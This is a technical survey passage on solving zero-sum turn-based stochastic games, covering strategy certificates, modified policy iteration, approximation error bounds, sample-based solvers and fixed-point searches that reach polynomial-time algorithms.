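A pair's totals can be close to the values of the game even when the pair is far from equilibrium, because the players' mistakes can cancel. In the ring game, where both players move around a ring of six states, suppose that Max never collects and Min always pays. Every Max state then has a total of 4.74 and every Min state 5.26, each within 0.53 of its true value. But Max could get 10 from any state by collecting at every step against this Min, and Min could pay nothing against this Max.

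A solver can also return a certificate that takes one pass to check. Suppose it returns a2 with the list (13.5, 15). One Bellman update with Max restricted to a2 turns this list into (13.5, 15.025). No entry has fallen, so further updates can't lower any entry either. They converge to the values a2 guarantees, which must therefore be at least 13.5 and 15. Similarly, if the solver returns b1 with the list (14.4, 16), an update with Min restricted to b1 gives (14.4, 15.96). No entry has risen, so b1 holds Max to at most 14.4 and 16. The two lists differ by at most 1, so (a2, b1) is a 1-equilibrium.

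Value iteration's stopping test, which uses the change in the last round, can also certify a pair of strategies. *Discrete-Time Zero-Sum Markov Games with Control, Stopping, and State-Dependent Discounting* (2026) applies the same idea to simultaneous-move games in which the discount varies with the state and players may also stop the game. It bounds the error by the difference between two successive lists of values, even when the players have infinitely many actions.

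### Between value iteration and strategy iteration

Value iteration updates a list once with each greedy strategy, and strategy iteration evaluates each strategy completely. A method between them applies a fixed number j of updates. As before, T_σ is the Bellman operator with Max restricted to σ, so Min still chooses freely:

```
choose any list v
repeat
    σ ← a greedy strategy of Max for v
    v ← the result of applying T_σ to v, j times in a row
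```

With j = 1 this method is value iteration, and as j grows it approaches strategy iteration. The j updates find Min's best reply in a game that lasts j moves and then pays out v. The method is called generalized or modified policy iteration, and Van der Wal described it for games in 1978.

An update with T_σ takes less work than a full Bellman update because it evaluates only one action in each of Max's states. Suppose Max owns 500 states with 100 actions each and Min owns 500 states with two actions each. A full Bellman update then evaluates 51,000 actions and an update with T_σ evaluates 1,500, so 34 updates with T_σ take as much work as one full update.

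In the running example with j = 5, starting from zero, the first greedy strategy is a1 and the second is a2. After two iterations, or ten restricted updates, the largest error is 5.50. Ten full rounds of value iteration leave a slightly smaller error of 4.99, because the first five restricted updates used the wrong action. If Max had many actions, the ten restricted updates would still take much less computation than the ten full rounds.

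The other shortcut keeps strategy iteration but ends the search for Min's best reply early. Let τ be a rough reply to σ, and let v be the totals for σ and τ. If none of Min's actions has a gain below −g at v, Min can't lower any total by more than g/(1 − γ), so σ guarantees at least v − g/(1 − γ). In the example, with a2 against b1, Min's best single switch has a gain of −0.09, so a2 guarantees at least 13.32 from state 1. Its exact guarantee is 13.66. To keep each evaluation accurate to within ε, a program can therefore stop the inner loop once g is at most (1 − γ)ε.

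### Why errors grow as γ approaches 1

Perolat, Scherrer and colleagues (2015), in *Approximate Dynamic Programming for Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Games*, bounded the damage from two kinds of error. The evaluation may be off by up to ε in any state, and the new strategy may fall short of the greedy one by up to ε′ in a single step. In the long run, Max's strategy then loses at most

(2γε + ε′)/(1 − γ)²

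from any state, for every j. Stephen Patek had proved this for strategy iteration in 1997. With one player, the bound is the same.

For strategy iteration the proof takes a few lines. Let w be the totals that the current strategy guarantees, and suppose first that only ε′ is present. The next strategy σ′ then satisfies T_{σ′}w ≥ Tw − ε′. Since Tw is at least w, one update with σ′ lowers w by at most ε′. The next update can lower the list by at most γε′ more, the one after by γ²ε′, and so on. In total,

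guarantee of σ′ ≥ Tw − ε′/(1 − γ).

An exact iteration reduces the largest error from e to at most γe, so an inexact one leaves an error of at most γe + ε′/(1 − γ). Over repeated iterations, this bound converges to ε′/(1 − γ)².

An evaluation error fits into the same argument. If σ′ is greedy for a list v that differs from w by at most ε, then

T_{σ′}w ≥ T_{σ′}v − γε = Tv − γε ≥ Tw − 2γε,

so the evaluation error has the effect of a greedy error of 2γε.

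One factor of 1/(1 − γ) arises because the player repeats a wrong choice at every visit to a state. The other arises because each iteration removes only a fraction 1 − γ of the old error and adds new error.

| Discount factor | Multiplier for ε | Multiplier for ε′ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 180 | 100 |
| 0.99 | 19,800 | 10,000 |
| 0.999 | 1,998,000 | 1,000,000 |

If payoffs lie between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99, no value exceeds 100, so the bound is uninformative even for an evaluation error of 0.01, where it equals 198. These bounds are for the worst case, and certifying the final strategy pair often gives a much smaller ε.

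The corresponding bound for games on the loss of a single greedy strategy goes back to *Value Function Approximation in Zero-Sum Markov Games* (2013), first published in 2002. The main theorem of Perolat and colleagues extends the analysis of one-player problems in *Approximate Modified Policy Iteration* (Scherrer, Gabillon and colleagues, 2012). It replaces the largest error with an average error over states. This suits programs that fit a formula or neural network to sampled values, because fitting controls average errors better than the largest one. But the bound also contains a coefficient for how far the players can steer play towards states with little weight in that average. *Provably Efficient Policy Optimization for Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Games* (2021) later used this analysis for methods that adjust the probabilities in a randomised strategy step by step.

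Pérolat, Piot and colleagues (2016) proved better error bounds for strategies that may change over time than for fixed ones in *On the Use of Non-Stationary Strategies…*. The same was already known for one player.

### Solving a game from samples

The methods so far take every transition probability as input. A solver can instead use a generative model, a simulator that draws a random next state from the correct distribution for any given state and action. Below, payoffs lie between 0 and 1, and sample counts omit constant and logarithmic factors.

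The obvious approach is value iteration with an average over sampled next states in place of the exact sum. An average of N samples is off by about 1/((1 − γ)√N), because the values spread over a range of up to 1/(1 − γ). Each round's error can be magnified by up to 1/(1 − γ)² in the final strategy, so keeping the final error to ε takes about 1/((1 − γ)⁶ε²) samples per action in each round. Over about 1/(1 − γ) rounds, the total is about 1/((1 − γ)⁷ε²) samples per action, which is a billion for γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1.

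Sidford, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Solving Discounted Stochastic Two-Player Games with Near-Optimal Time and Sample Complexity*, reduced the total for a turn-based game to the order of

m/((1 − γ)³ε²)

samples for any ε between 0 and 1. In the same example this is 100,000 per action. With high probability, the algorithm returns an ε-equilibrium. Its running time is proportional to the number of samples, up to logarithms, and it stores only about one number per action. No algorithm can do much better, because even one-player problems need this many samples in the worst case.

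The first of three ideas behind the saving is a reference list v₀. The algorithm estimates the average of v₀ over each action's next states once, with many samples. In later rounds it estimates only the average of v − v₀, where v is the current list, and adds this to the first estimate. This reduces the variance, since v − v₀ is small. Suppose a phase starts with a list within u of the true values and aims to halve that error. The differences are then of size u, and the tolerable error per round is about (1 − γ)u. The number of samples needed depends on the ratio of these two sizes, so u cancels, and 1/(1 − γ)² samples per action are enough for a round, or 100 for γ = 0.9. At the end of the phase, the improved list becomes the next reference. Seven phases reduce an error of 10 to below 0.1.

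The second idea is to bound the total random error more tightly. Along a play, the variances of the next state's value add up to the variance of the total payoff, which is at most of the order of 1/(1 − γ)². About 1/(1 − γ) steps matter, so a typical step has a variance of only about 1/(1 − γ). Adding up the standard deviations of the sampling errors over these steps gives about 1/((1 − γ)^1.5·√N), which falls to ε when N is about 1/((1 − γ)³ε²). Bounding each step's standard deviation separately, by 1/(1 − γ), would give the larger total 1/((1 − γ)²√N).

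Third, the algorithm avoids the usual loss of a greedy strategy by keeping its errors one-sided. When it computes Min's strategy, it raises each estimate by its margin of error and changes an action only if the estimates remain an upper bound on the payoff Max can get against that strategy. This is the one-pass certificate described earlier, maintained throughout the run. A second run with the players' roles reversed produces Max's strategy and a lower bound on the payoff it guarantees.

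The one-player proof behind the variance argument follows the errors along an optimal strategy, which works because a maximum is at least as large as the worth of the optimal action. In the other player's states the inequality is reversed, so the proof doesn't carry over directly. Sidford and colleagues instead compare the list with a specially built strategy that changes over time. They also considered strategy iteration with approximate answers to the one-player problems, but the best analysis requires solving about 1/(1 − γ) of them, which would take more samples in total than the one-player case.

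Sampling can also be useful when the probabilities are known, because a program can draw the samples itself. The computation it needs doesn't grow with the number of next states, while value iteration takes about n·m/(1 − γ) multiplications if every action can lead to every state. In that case, sampling takes less computation when n exceeds about 1/((1 − γ)²ε²), which is 10,000 states for γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1. With the same γ and ε = 0.001, the threshold rises to 100 million states. Sampling helps little if each action leads to only a few states.

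*Truncated Variance-Reduced Value Iteration*, by Jin, Karmarkar and colleagues, has since improved the running time for one player. When the probabilities are known and z of them are nonzero, the method takes about z + m/(1 − γ)² operations. With 1,000 states, 2,000 actions and γ = 0.99, the formula gives at most 22 million, while 1,146 rounds of value iteration take 2.3 billion. With a simulator, the method's running time matches the lower bound for ε up to 1/√(1 − γ), which is 10 for this γ.

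### Planning inside a learned game

A simpler way to use a simulator is to draw the same number of samples for every action, count how often each next state comes up, and treat these frequencies as the true probabilities. Any planner can then solve the resulting game.

In the running example, the only probability to learn is that of the coin flip in b2. Let p be the observed frequency of moves to state 1. In the learned game, Min prefers b2 to b1 when p is above 0.437, and Max prefers a2 for every p. After 100 flips, the probability that p is below 0.437 is about 0.1, in which case Min plays b1 and loses up to 0.62. After 1,000 flips, that probability is less than 0.0001.

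Proving that this works in general is difficult because the planner chooses its strategy using the same samples that were used to learn the game, so it may favour actions that only look good because of sampling errors. For a strategy chosen in advance, however, standard statistics show that the learned game gives nearly the right totals.

Cui and Yang (2020), in *Minimax Sample Complexity for Turn-based Stochastic Game*, solved this problem by adding a small random bonus, between 0 and some number ξ, to every payoff before planning. The bonus breaks near-ties. Raising the payoff of one action raises its own worth faster than that of any other action in the same state, by a factor of at least 1/γ, so two actions stay nearly equal only for a narrow range of bonuses. If every state has the same number of actions, then with probability 1 − p the best action in each state beats the others by at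 least

ξ·p·(1 − γ)/(4·n·m).

The proof replaces one action with a loop back to the state where it is taken, to separate the strategy from that action's samples. The loop doesn't depend on those samples, and with the right payoff it leaves the game's values unchanged. A grid of possible payoffs gives a limited list of candidate strategies, and the gap ensures that the planner's strategy is one of them.

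The bound is again of the order of m/((1 − γ)³ε²) samples, but it holds for every ε up to 1/(1 − γ). Cui and Yang's ε measures how far each player's guarantee is from the value of the game, so the pair of strategies is a 2ε-equilibrium in the sense used here. Their earlier paper, *Is Plug-in Solver Sample-Efficient for Feature-based Reinforcement Learning?* (2020), showed only that the pair's totals are close to the values, a weaker property that the ring game shows to be misleading.

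The theorem assumes that the planner solves the perturbed learned game exactly. Strategy iteration, which Cui and Yang suggest, does this. They also write that one-player techniques would extend the result to approximate planners, but they don't prove it. Value iteration can meet the requirement too, because the bonuses create a known gap. In the game with 1,000 states and two actions in each, with γ = 0.9, bonuses of up to 0.001 and p = 0.01, the gap is at least about 10⁻¹³, and about 310 rounds are enough to make the greedy pair exactly optimal. The bonuses add at most 0.04 to each player's loss.

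Zhang, Kakade and colleagues (2020), in *Model-Based Multi-Agent RL in Zero-Sum Markov Games…*, studied simultaneous moves and included the planner's error in the guarantee. Suppose the planner's strategies are within ε_opt of optimal in the learned game. How much this error matters depends on the planner. For an arbitrary planner, Zhang and colleagues take its values and solve each state's matrix game once more. The resulting pair is an equilibrium up to

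4ε/(1 − γ) + 36γ·ε_opt/(1 − γ)²,

where ε is the accuracy that the number of samples would give for the values. Because of the factor in front of ε, the number of samples needed for a given final accuracy rises to the order of 1/((1 − γ)⁵ε²) for each combination of actions.

If the planner is smooth, meaning that its strategies change by at most a constant times the change in the learned game's values, the pair is an equilibrium up to 2ε + 8ε_opt/(1 − γ), and the exponent goes back to 3. For γ = 0.99, this bound multiplies the planner's error by 800 instead of 356,400.

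Ordinary strategy iteration is not smooth, since a tiny change in an estimate can make it replace an action completely. One way to make it smooth is to penalize concentrating on few actions in each state's matrix game, so that the game's solution is unique and changes gradually with the estimates. Cui and Yang call this kind of planning computationally intractable. That seems too strong for the penalized version, since Zhang and colleagues show that it is a well-behaved problem that standard methods solve efficiently once the values are known. Turn-based games don't need the penalty.

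| Solver | Moves | Largest ε covered | For γ = 0.99 | Samples per action at that ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sidford and colleagues | In turn | 1 | 1 | 1,000,000 |
| Zhang and colleagues, smooth planner | Simultaneous | 1/√(1 − γ) | 10 | 10,000 (per combination) |
| Cui and Yang | In turn | 1/(1 − γ) | 100 | 100 |

The range of ε matters when a rough answer is enough. For γ = 0.99, values can be as large as 100, so an error of 5 might be acceptable. The theorem of Sidford and colleagues requires at least a million samples per action, whereas Cui and Yang's requires about 40,000 for that error. At the top of the range, ε = 100, any answer is accurate enough and no samples are needed.

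With simultaneous moves, a learned game needs samples for every combination of actions, which means 100 combinations per state if each player has ten actions. When the payoffs are known in advance, the proven minimum number of samples grows only with the sum of the action counts, here 20. If the payoffs become known only after the sampling, Zhang and colleagues prove that the number of samples must grow with the product, but the same learned game can then be used for many payoff functions. The planner can also be approximate, as in *A New Policy Iteration Algorithm For Reinforcement Learning in Zero-Sum Markov Games*, which combines the sampling phase of Zhang and colleagues with its own version of generalized policy iteration.

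### From approximate to exact solutions

An approximate solver can also speed up exact solving by proving that some actions are not optimal. Suppose a list v is within δ of the true values v*. The gain of any action at v then differs from its gain at v* by at most (1 + γ)δ, because the value of its own state may be off by δ and the discounted value of the next state by γδ. Optimal actions have gain 0 at v*, so an action of Max's with a gain below −(1 + γ)δ at v cannot be optimal, and the solver can delete it. The same holds for an action of Min's with a gain above (1 + γ)δ.

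In the running example, seven rounds of value iteration from zero, combined with the bounds from the last change, give the values to within 0.038. The threshold is then 0.073. At the midpoints of the bounds, a1 has a gain of −0.37 and b1 a gain of 0.12, so both go, and only the optimal pair is left. The worst-case guarantee for value iteration took 137 rounds. (Testing the greedy pair directly is faster still in this game, but that test gives no partial progress when the pair is wrong in a single state.)

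Graur, Sidford and Tu (2026), in *Randomization for Faster Exact Optimization of Discounted Markov Decision Processes*, built an exact method for one player on this test. Each round does the following:

1. Choose any strategy from the remaining actions and solve its linear equations.
2. Replace every payoff with the action's gain at these totals. This leaves the optimal strategies the same, and the new values are the amounts by which the old totals fall short.
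3. Solve the new problem approximately, with an error that is a small fraction of the largest gain.
4. Delete every action that fails the test. If none fails, the strategy is optimal.

Because of step 2, the method does not depend on the size of the payoffs. If a strategy is within a millionth of optimal, the new payoffs that matter are also tiny, so a fixed relative accuracy is enough. Unless the chosen strategy is optimal, it contains an action that fails the test, so the method takes O(m) rounds.

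With value iteration as the approximate solver, the total time is of the order of

n^ω·m + (n·m²/(1 − γ))·log(1/(1 − γ)),

where n^ω, with ω below 2.372, is the cost of solving a linear system by fast matrix multiplication. The corresponding bound for Howard's policy iteration has the factor (1/(1 − γ))·log(1/(1 − γ)) on both terms.

Choosing the strategy uniformly at random reduces the expected number of rounds to the order of n·log m. With a single state, a random action is on average in the middle of the ranking, and the test deletes that action and all worse ones. Graur and colleagues prove that in general the number of remaining strategies at least halves in expectation. For 1,000 states with 100 actions each, this means about 6,600 rounds instead of up to 99,000. With two actions per state, choosing at random hardly reduces the number of rounds.

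The paper covers one player, but the reduction also works for two. Take a pair of strategies with totals v, and let D be the largest distance between v and v*. Let R be the largest improvement that either player could make with one switch, so R = ‖Tv − v‖. Since T shrinks distances,

R/(1 + γ) ≤ D ≤ R/(1 − γ).

Let L be the largest loss of any action in the pair, meaning the size of its gain at v*. By the argument used for a single strategy earlier, D is at most L/(1 − γ). Now run value iteration on the game, starting from v, until the error is at most δ = (1 − γ)R/(3(1 + γ)²). Then

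2(1 + γ)δ = (2/3)·(1 − γ)·R/(1 + γ) ≤ (2/3)·(1 − γ)·D ≤ (2/3)·L,

so the pair's worst action has a gain at the new list that exceeds the threshold, and the test deletes it. If R is 0, the pair is already optimal. Starting from v does the job of the shifted payoffs, since the starting error is at most R/(1 − γ) and R cancels from the number of rounds. For γ = 0.9, 67 rounds are always enough. The proof for random choices uses only the ranking of the actions by their losses, so it carries over too.

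Each stage solves one linear system for both players together, without computing an exact best reply. For the game with 1,000 states, 2,000 actions and γ = 0.9, the method takes at most 1,001 stages of about 470 million multiplications each, or 4.7·10¹¹ in total. The proven bound for strategy iteration with its inner loop is about 4·10¹⁶ multiplications, though real runs usually stop far sooner.

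For one player, Graur and colleagues can replace value iteration with linear programming methods, so the running time depends on 1/(1 − γ) only logarithmically. With two players, the replacement would have to be a solver for games, such as the fixed-point searches whose complexity hardly depends on γ.

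## Fixed-point search when the discount factor is close to 1

Value iteration takes about 2.3/(1 − γ) rounds per decimal digit of accuracy, and the common forms of strategy iteration can take exponentially many iterations when γ is part of the input. In 2026 several groups avoided both problems by searching directly for v*, the fixed point of the Bellman operator T. The fastest of these searches takes polynomial time on every turn-based stochastic game, however close γ is to 1.

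### Where such discount factors come from

A simple stochastic game has no discount, so solving one with a discounted method requires adding a chance that play ends after each move. This chance must be small enough to leave the best strategies unchanged.

In the coin game with 20 coin-flip vertices, the pebble needs about two million flips to reach the target. A stopping probability of 10⁻⁶ per flip lowers its chance of getting there from 1 to 0.32. Keeping that chance above 0.99 requires a stopping probability below about 5·10⁻⁹, and each additional vertex halves this limit, so with 100 vertices it is about 4·10⁻³³. The corresponding γ can be written in about 110 binary digits, but value iteration would need some 6·10³² rounds per decimal digit of accuracy.

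Andersson and Miltersen proved in 2009 that many kinds of turn-based game are equally hard, in the sense that a polynomial-time algorithm for one would give a polynomial-time algorithm for all. They include simple stochastic games and games with discounted payoffs, average payoffs, payoffs only at the end, or the parity condition. All of them may have chance moves, and in discounted games the discount factor γ is part of the input. The proof uses Turing reductions, in which an algorithm for one kind of game may call a solver for another kind many times.

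Solving average-payoff games through discounted games also requires γ close to 1, because γ has to exceed the threshold above which the optimal strategies stay the same. Gaubert, Grand-Clément and Katz (2025) study this Blackwell threshold in *Thresholds for Sensitive Optimality and Blackwell Optimality in Stochastic Games*. The threshold can be exponentially close to 1 even with one player and one chance state, according to a result that Lu, Xiao and Fang (2026) cite in *A Polynomial Algorithm for Stochastic Mean-Payoff Games*.

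Deterministic games with average payoffs are a special case, and parity games translate into them. Soleymani and Farina note that a fast algorithm would therefore also speed up model checking for the modal μ-calculus, a logic for specifying how programs should behave.

### An easy answer to check

A good strategy for Max proves that a simple stochastic game has value at least 1/2, because a one-player computation can then confirm the claim. A good strategy for Min likewise proves that the value is below 1/2. Deciding whether the value is at least 1/2 therefore has short, checkable proofs for both answers, which places the problem in NP ∩ coNP and makes it very unlikely to be NP-hard.

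Discounted games are also in the smaller class UP ∩ coUP, where the proof of each answer is unique. The list v* can serve as the proof, and it is unique because T has only one fixed point. Chen, Li and Yannakakis (2026), in *A Decomposition Theorem and a Simple Algorithm for Contraction Fixed Points*, describe this argument as the simplest way to prove membership.

Nobody found a polynomial-time algorithm for these games in the three decades after Condon's 1992 paper. Chatterjee, Meggendorfer and colleagues called the problem one of the rare combinatorial problems that are in NP ∩ coNP but not known to be solvable in polynomial time. At that point, the best randomised algorithms took subexponential time, and all known deterministic algorithms took exponential time in the worst case.

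### Why bisection is not enough

If we rescale the payoffs so that every value lies between 0 and 1, a list of n values is a point in an n-dimensional cube. T maps this cube into itself, and v* is the only fixed point of T.

With one state, bisection finds v* quickly. If T maps the midpoint of an interval containing v* to a higher value, v* is also above the midpoint. Each evaluation of T gives one more binary digit of v*, whatever the value of γ.

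With several states, T may move an entry away from its true value. In the running example, T turns the list (10, 15) into (13.5, 12). The entry for state 1 moves towards its true value of 13.66, but the entry for state 2 falls from 15 to 12, further from its true value of 15.17.

The direction is always right for the state with the largest error. If that error is e, T moves the entry from distance e to within γe of its true value, so the entry must have moved towards that value. For the other states the direction may be wrong, and we don't know in advance which state has the largest error.

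Chen, Li and Yannakakis had already shown that about n·log(1/ε) evaluations of T are enough to find a list that T changes by at most ε in any state, whatever γ is. Their method evaluates T at a "balanced point" of the set of lists that are still possible, chosen so that any result rules out a good share of them. The obstacle is finding that point, which could take (1/ε)ⁿ steps by brute force.

Their 2026 paper trades evaluations for computing time. It splits the states into two blocks. An outer search guesses the values in one block, and for each guess an inner search finds matching values in the other. The outer search works only if the inner answers to any two guesses differ by no more than the guesses do. Chen and colleagues ensure this by confining each inner search to the region shared by boxes around all earlier inner answers. This region exists because every two boxes overlap and their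 sides are parallel to the axes.

The number of evaluations for the whole problem is the product of the numbers for the blocks. Feodorov and Haslebacher found that dividing the states into √n blocks of √n states each works well, for example 100 blocks of 100 states for a game with 10,000. Choosing the next point within a block takes at most (n·log(1/ε))^(O(√n)) steps. Each block needs polynomially many evaluations, and the product over √n blocks is of the same order. This gave the first deterministic subexponential algorithm for simple stochastic games.

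Chen and colleagues later removed the brute-force step more directly. The balanced point is a fixed point of another map that never increases distances, so an older fixed-point search can find it.

### Cutting the box by an eighth

Soleymani and Farina's algorithm of October 2026 maintains a cube with sides of length D that contains v*. In each round, for each state, it moves one of the two opposite faces inward by D/8, so the new cube has sides of length 7D/8. A safe move always exists, because at least one of the two faces is at least D/2 away from the state's true value. If the true value is within D/8 of a face, that face must stay where it is. Otherwise, the algorithm can move either face.

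Cutting the cube takes about 5.2 rounds per binary digit of accuracy, whatever γ is. Suppose a game has 100 states, payoffs between 0 and 1, and γ = 1 − 2⁻²⁰, with payoffs and probabilities given to two decimal places. Recovering the exact optimal strategies from approximate values then requires shrinking the initial uncertainty by about 2,800 binary digits. The bound for value iteration is about two billion rounds, while cutting the cube takes about 14,600.

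Each cut takes a lot of computation because the algorithm must use labels to identify which faces are close to v* without knowing v*. The slack of a face is its distance to v*. A labeling with accuracy τ marks every face whose slack is within τ of the smallest as "low" and every face whose slack is within τ of the largest as "high". Other faces may get either label. If some face must get both labels, all slacks are within 2τ of each other, so the centre of the cube is within τ of v* and the search can stop.

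The algorithm needs labels with accuracy D/8, but it starts from far less accurate ones:

1. Sort the states by the length of the box's side for that state, and separate those below the median from those above it.
2. Solve the fixed-point problem for each group on its own, with the other states held at the centre of the box. Each problem has at most half as many states.
3. Combine the answers into one list. If T barely changes the list, it is an approximate fixed point, and the search is over. Otherwise the list yields labels with an accuracy proportional to 1 − γ.
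4. Repeat this for several altered boxes and give each face the label that wins a vote.

The voting in step 4 uses AdaBoost, a method from machine learning that combines many weak classifiers into a strong one. Because step 2 calls the whole algorithm on half as many states, the cost multiplies at each of about log₂ n levels. For an accuracy of ε, the total number of operations and evaluations is at most

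(log(1/((1 − γ)ε)))^(C·log² n)

for some constant C. When 1/((1 − γ)ε) has polynomially many digits, this is exp(O(log³ n)), where the previous best bound was exp(O(√n·log² n)).

This quasipolynomial bound is not very informative for games of ordinary size. If C = 1 and the logarithm in the base is 1,000, the bound for a game with 1,024 states, half of them Max's, and two actions per state is about 10³⁰⁰, while Max has only about 10¹⁵⁴ strategies. At 4,096 states, the bound is smaller than the number of strategies, but it is still about 10⁴³², compared with 10⁶¹⁶ strategies.

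The algorithm requires only that T not increase distances, so it also works without a discount. Multiplying T by 1 − ε/2 makes it shrink distances, and a list close to the fixed point of this scaled operator is an approximate fixed point of T. The algorithm also approximates the values of Shapley's games with simultaneous moves.

On the night of 6 October, OpenAI published similar results for games with average payoffs in a release of 722 manuscripts, which Fortnow (2026) describes in *Open No More*. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), an index that Fortnow had the AI model Claude compile, lists them as quasipolynomial algorithms for mean-payoff, stochastic and parity games. According to Lu and colleagues, one of them finds all states with a nonnegative average payoff in 2^(O(log² L)) operations, where L is the input length. Subtracting a number from every payoff turns this into a test of whether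 a state's value is at least that number, so repeated tests locate the value.

These algorithms rely on a different property of T, that raising some entries of a list never lowers any entry of the result. A search that uses only this property can't be polynomial. Soleymani and Farina cite a proof that finding a fixed point of an order-preserving map on a grid with N points per side takes at least (log N)^(Ω(log n)) evaluations in n dimensions, even for randomised methods. The polynomial algorithms from November therefore use the bound on distances.

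### A search that takes polynomial time

Kalai (2026) reported on 28 November, in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News*, that there is a polynomial-time algorithm for finding the optimal strategy in a turn-based stochastic game, also called a zero-sum stochastic game with perfect information. The post discusses it alongside two results that OpenAI had released four days earlier, the strongly polynomial algorithm for linear programming and the disproof of the polynomial Hirsch conjecture.

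That conjecture said that a path of polynomial length along the edges connects any two corners of a polytope. Because it is false, a simplex method that only moves from corner to corner can't be polynomial for all linear programs, as Huiberts explains. A fast switching rule for games could still exist, because one switch per state is enough to turn any strategy into any other.

OpenAI's *Strongly polynomial linear programming* contains a search that Lu and colleagues adapted to fixed points. It relies on T giving the right direction for the state with the largest error. The search keeps a large pool of weighted guesses about the true values and chooses the list of values to test so that no answer can increase the total weight. Guesses that agree with the answer gain weight, and the others lose it.

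The one-state version shows why this works. Suppose there are 1,000 possible values and one guess for each, all with weight 1. The search tests the weighted median at each step. If T moves it up, every guess above the median gains a sixteenth of its weight, and every other guess loses a sixteenth. At most half of the total weight lies above the median, so the total doesn't grow. The correct guess gains every time, and after 114 gains it would weigh more than the initial total of 1,000, so the search must have tested the true value by then.

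With many states, some of the directions are wrong, and the search must ensure that the correct guesses still gain on average. Each guess then covers four state-and-direction pairs. Before testing a list, the search passes it to a deeper recursive call and tests what that call returns. It combines the results by taking the median for each state.

The number of guesses is exponential in the number of digits, but the number of tests grows only with the logarithm of the number of guesses, and the program groups guesses that behave alike instead of storing each one. Lu and colleagues prove that if T never increases distances, the search takes time polynomial in n and q to find a list that T changes by at most 2^(−q).

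That is enough to solve every turn-based stochastic game. In a discounted game, a list that T changes by at most R is within R/(1 − γ) of v*, so a γ with more digits requires only proportionally more digits of accuracy. Once the error is small enough, the greedy strategies are exactly optimal, and the number of digits needed is polynomial in the length of the input. Andersson and Miltersen's translations extend the result to simple stochastic games and average payoffs. The same search approximates the values of simultaneous-move games.

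The proven bound on the number of tests is of the order of n⁶⁰ times a logarithmic factor. With the constants in the proof, even the two-state running example requires more than 10⁴⁰ tests, although strategy iteration solves that game with three systems of linear equations.

A linear program can find Min's best reply, so the linear programming result also makes the inner loop of strategy iteration strongly polynomial for every γ, with or without chance moves. It doesn't change the number of outer iterations, which is still exponential on Friedmann's games.

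### Halving the gap between two strategies

The search just described becomes slower as the input numbers get longer. Lu and colleagues use it as one step of a method that avoids this for deterministic games. The method keeps a strategy for each player, as in the certificate for an ε-equilibrium:

1. Compute w(s), the total that Max's strategy guarantees from each state s, and u(s), the most that Max can get against Min's strategy. Let Δ be the largest difference u(s) − w(s). If Δ = 0, both strategies are optimal.
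2. Let y be the midpoint (w + u)/2, let H = Δ/4, and let g(a) be the gain of each action at the totals y.
3. Find a correction c(s) for every state such that, in Max's states, c(s) is the largest value of g(a) + c(t) over the actions a, where t is the state that a leads to. In Min's states it is the smallest. Any result above H counts as H, and any result below −H counts as −H.
4. Max switches to the best action from step 3 in each state where y(s) + c(s) − H is above w(s). Min does the same where y(s) + c(s) + H is below u(s).
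5. Return to step 1.

Both players switch at once here, which made the method of Pollatschek and Avi-Itzhak cycle forever on the ring game. Starting from the same two mistakes, in X1 and Y1, the new method has Δ = 9.1 and H = 2.275. One solution of step 3 gives these numbers:

| State | Guarantee w | Upper limit u | Midpoint y | Correction c | New lower bound | New upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
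| X1 | 0 | 9.10 | 4.55 | 0.63 | 2.91 | 7.46 |
| X2 | 1 | 9 | 5 | 0.32 | 3.04 | 7.59 |
| X3 | 1.81 | 10 | 5.91 | −0.63 | 3.00 | 7.55 |
| Y1 | 0.90 | 10 | 5.45 | −0.63 | 2.54 | 7.09 |
| Y2 | 1 | 9 | 5 | −0.32 | 2.41 | 6.96 |
| Y3 | 0 | 8.19 | 4.10 | 0.63 | 2.45 | 7.00 |

In every state, the optimal action determines the correction. The first round removes both mistakes and reduces the gap from 9.1 to 0.

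In general, each round at least halves the gap. To see why, let q(s) be the larger of w(s) and y(s) + c(s) − H. We want to show that Max's new strategy guarantees q. It is enough to show that one Bellman update with that strategy never lowers q.

If q(s) = w(s), the old action is still in place or the state is Min's. Either way, the update gives at least w(s), because q is nowhere below w. Now suppose that q(s) = y(s) + c(s) − H is above w(s). The correction can't have been cut off at −H, since y(s) − 2H is at most w(s). So the action a that Max uses, or any action of Min's, satisfies g(a) + c(t) ≥ c(s). The update then changes q(s) by at least

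g(a) + c(t) − c(s) + (1 − γ)·(H − c(t)) ≥ 0.

The same argument with the roles exchanged shows that Min's new strategy holds Max to at most y + c + H. The two bounds differ by 2H, which is half the old gap. The equations in step 3 contain no discount on c(t), so a γ close to 1 doesn't make them harder to solve.

Halving alone would still take more rounds for numbers with more digits. But in a deterministic game, play under any pair of strategies follows a path into a loop, so each total is a sum of at most n terms from a fixed list of m·n·(n + 1) numbers. The list contains the discounted payoffs γʰ·r(a) and the same payoffs divided by 1 − γᵇ, where b is the number of steps in the loop. Every positive gap is a difference of two such totals, and Lu and colleagues prove that such differences can only have certain sizes.

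For example, suppose the list contains only 10¹⁰⁰ and 1, and a difference may use at most ten terms. A positive difference is then either at most 10 or at least 10¹⁰⁰ − 9. No gap can lie between these two values, so the halving skips that range. In general, the possible gaps fall into at most m·n·(n + 1) ranges. The number of halvings within each range is polynomial in n and m and doesn't depend on the payoffs or γ.

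The remaining steps are strongly polynomial too. Step 1 needs two one-player computations, which in a deterministic game only compare paths of fewer than n steps followed by loops of at most n steps. For step 3, the method replaces the gains and H with short whole numbers that preserve the outcome of every relevant comparison. It runs the polynomial-time search on these short numbers, identifies which action determines each correction, and then solves for the corrections using the original numbers.

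This gives a strongly polynomial algorithm for deterministic two-player games at every discount factor. Friedmann's discounted games and the games of Mei and of Qiao and Yao are deterministic, so the algorithm solves all of them in polynomial time. It also works for deterministic games with average payoffs and therefore for parity games, for which the best earlier bound was quasipolynomial.

### Chance states, one at a time

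Lu and colleagues extend the method to games with k chance states, where a random draw determines the next state. They replace one chance state with an end state of unknown value x, then find x.

In the running example, only b2 has a random outcome. Let x be the value of its coin flip, which is the average of v(1) and v(2). If we guess x = 14, b2 is worth 2.2 + 0.9·14 = 14.8, so v(1) = 13.32 and the average is 14.06, which means the guess was too low. If we guess 15, the average is 14.92, so the guess was too high. Exactly one guess equals the average it produces, because raising x by 1 raises the other values by at most γ < 1. Here that guess is 418/29, or about 14.41.

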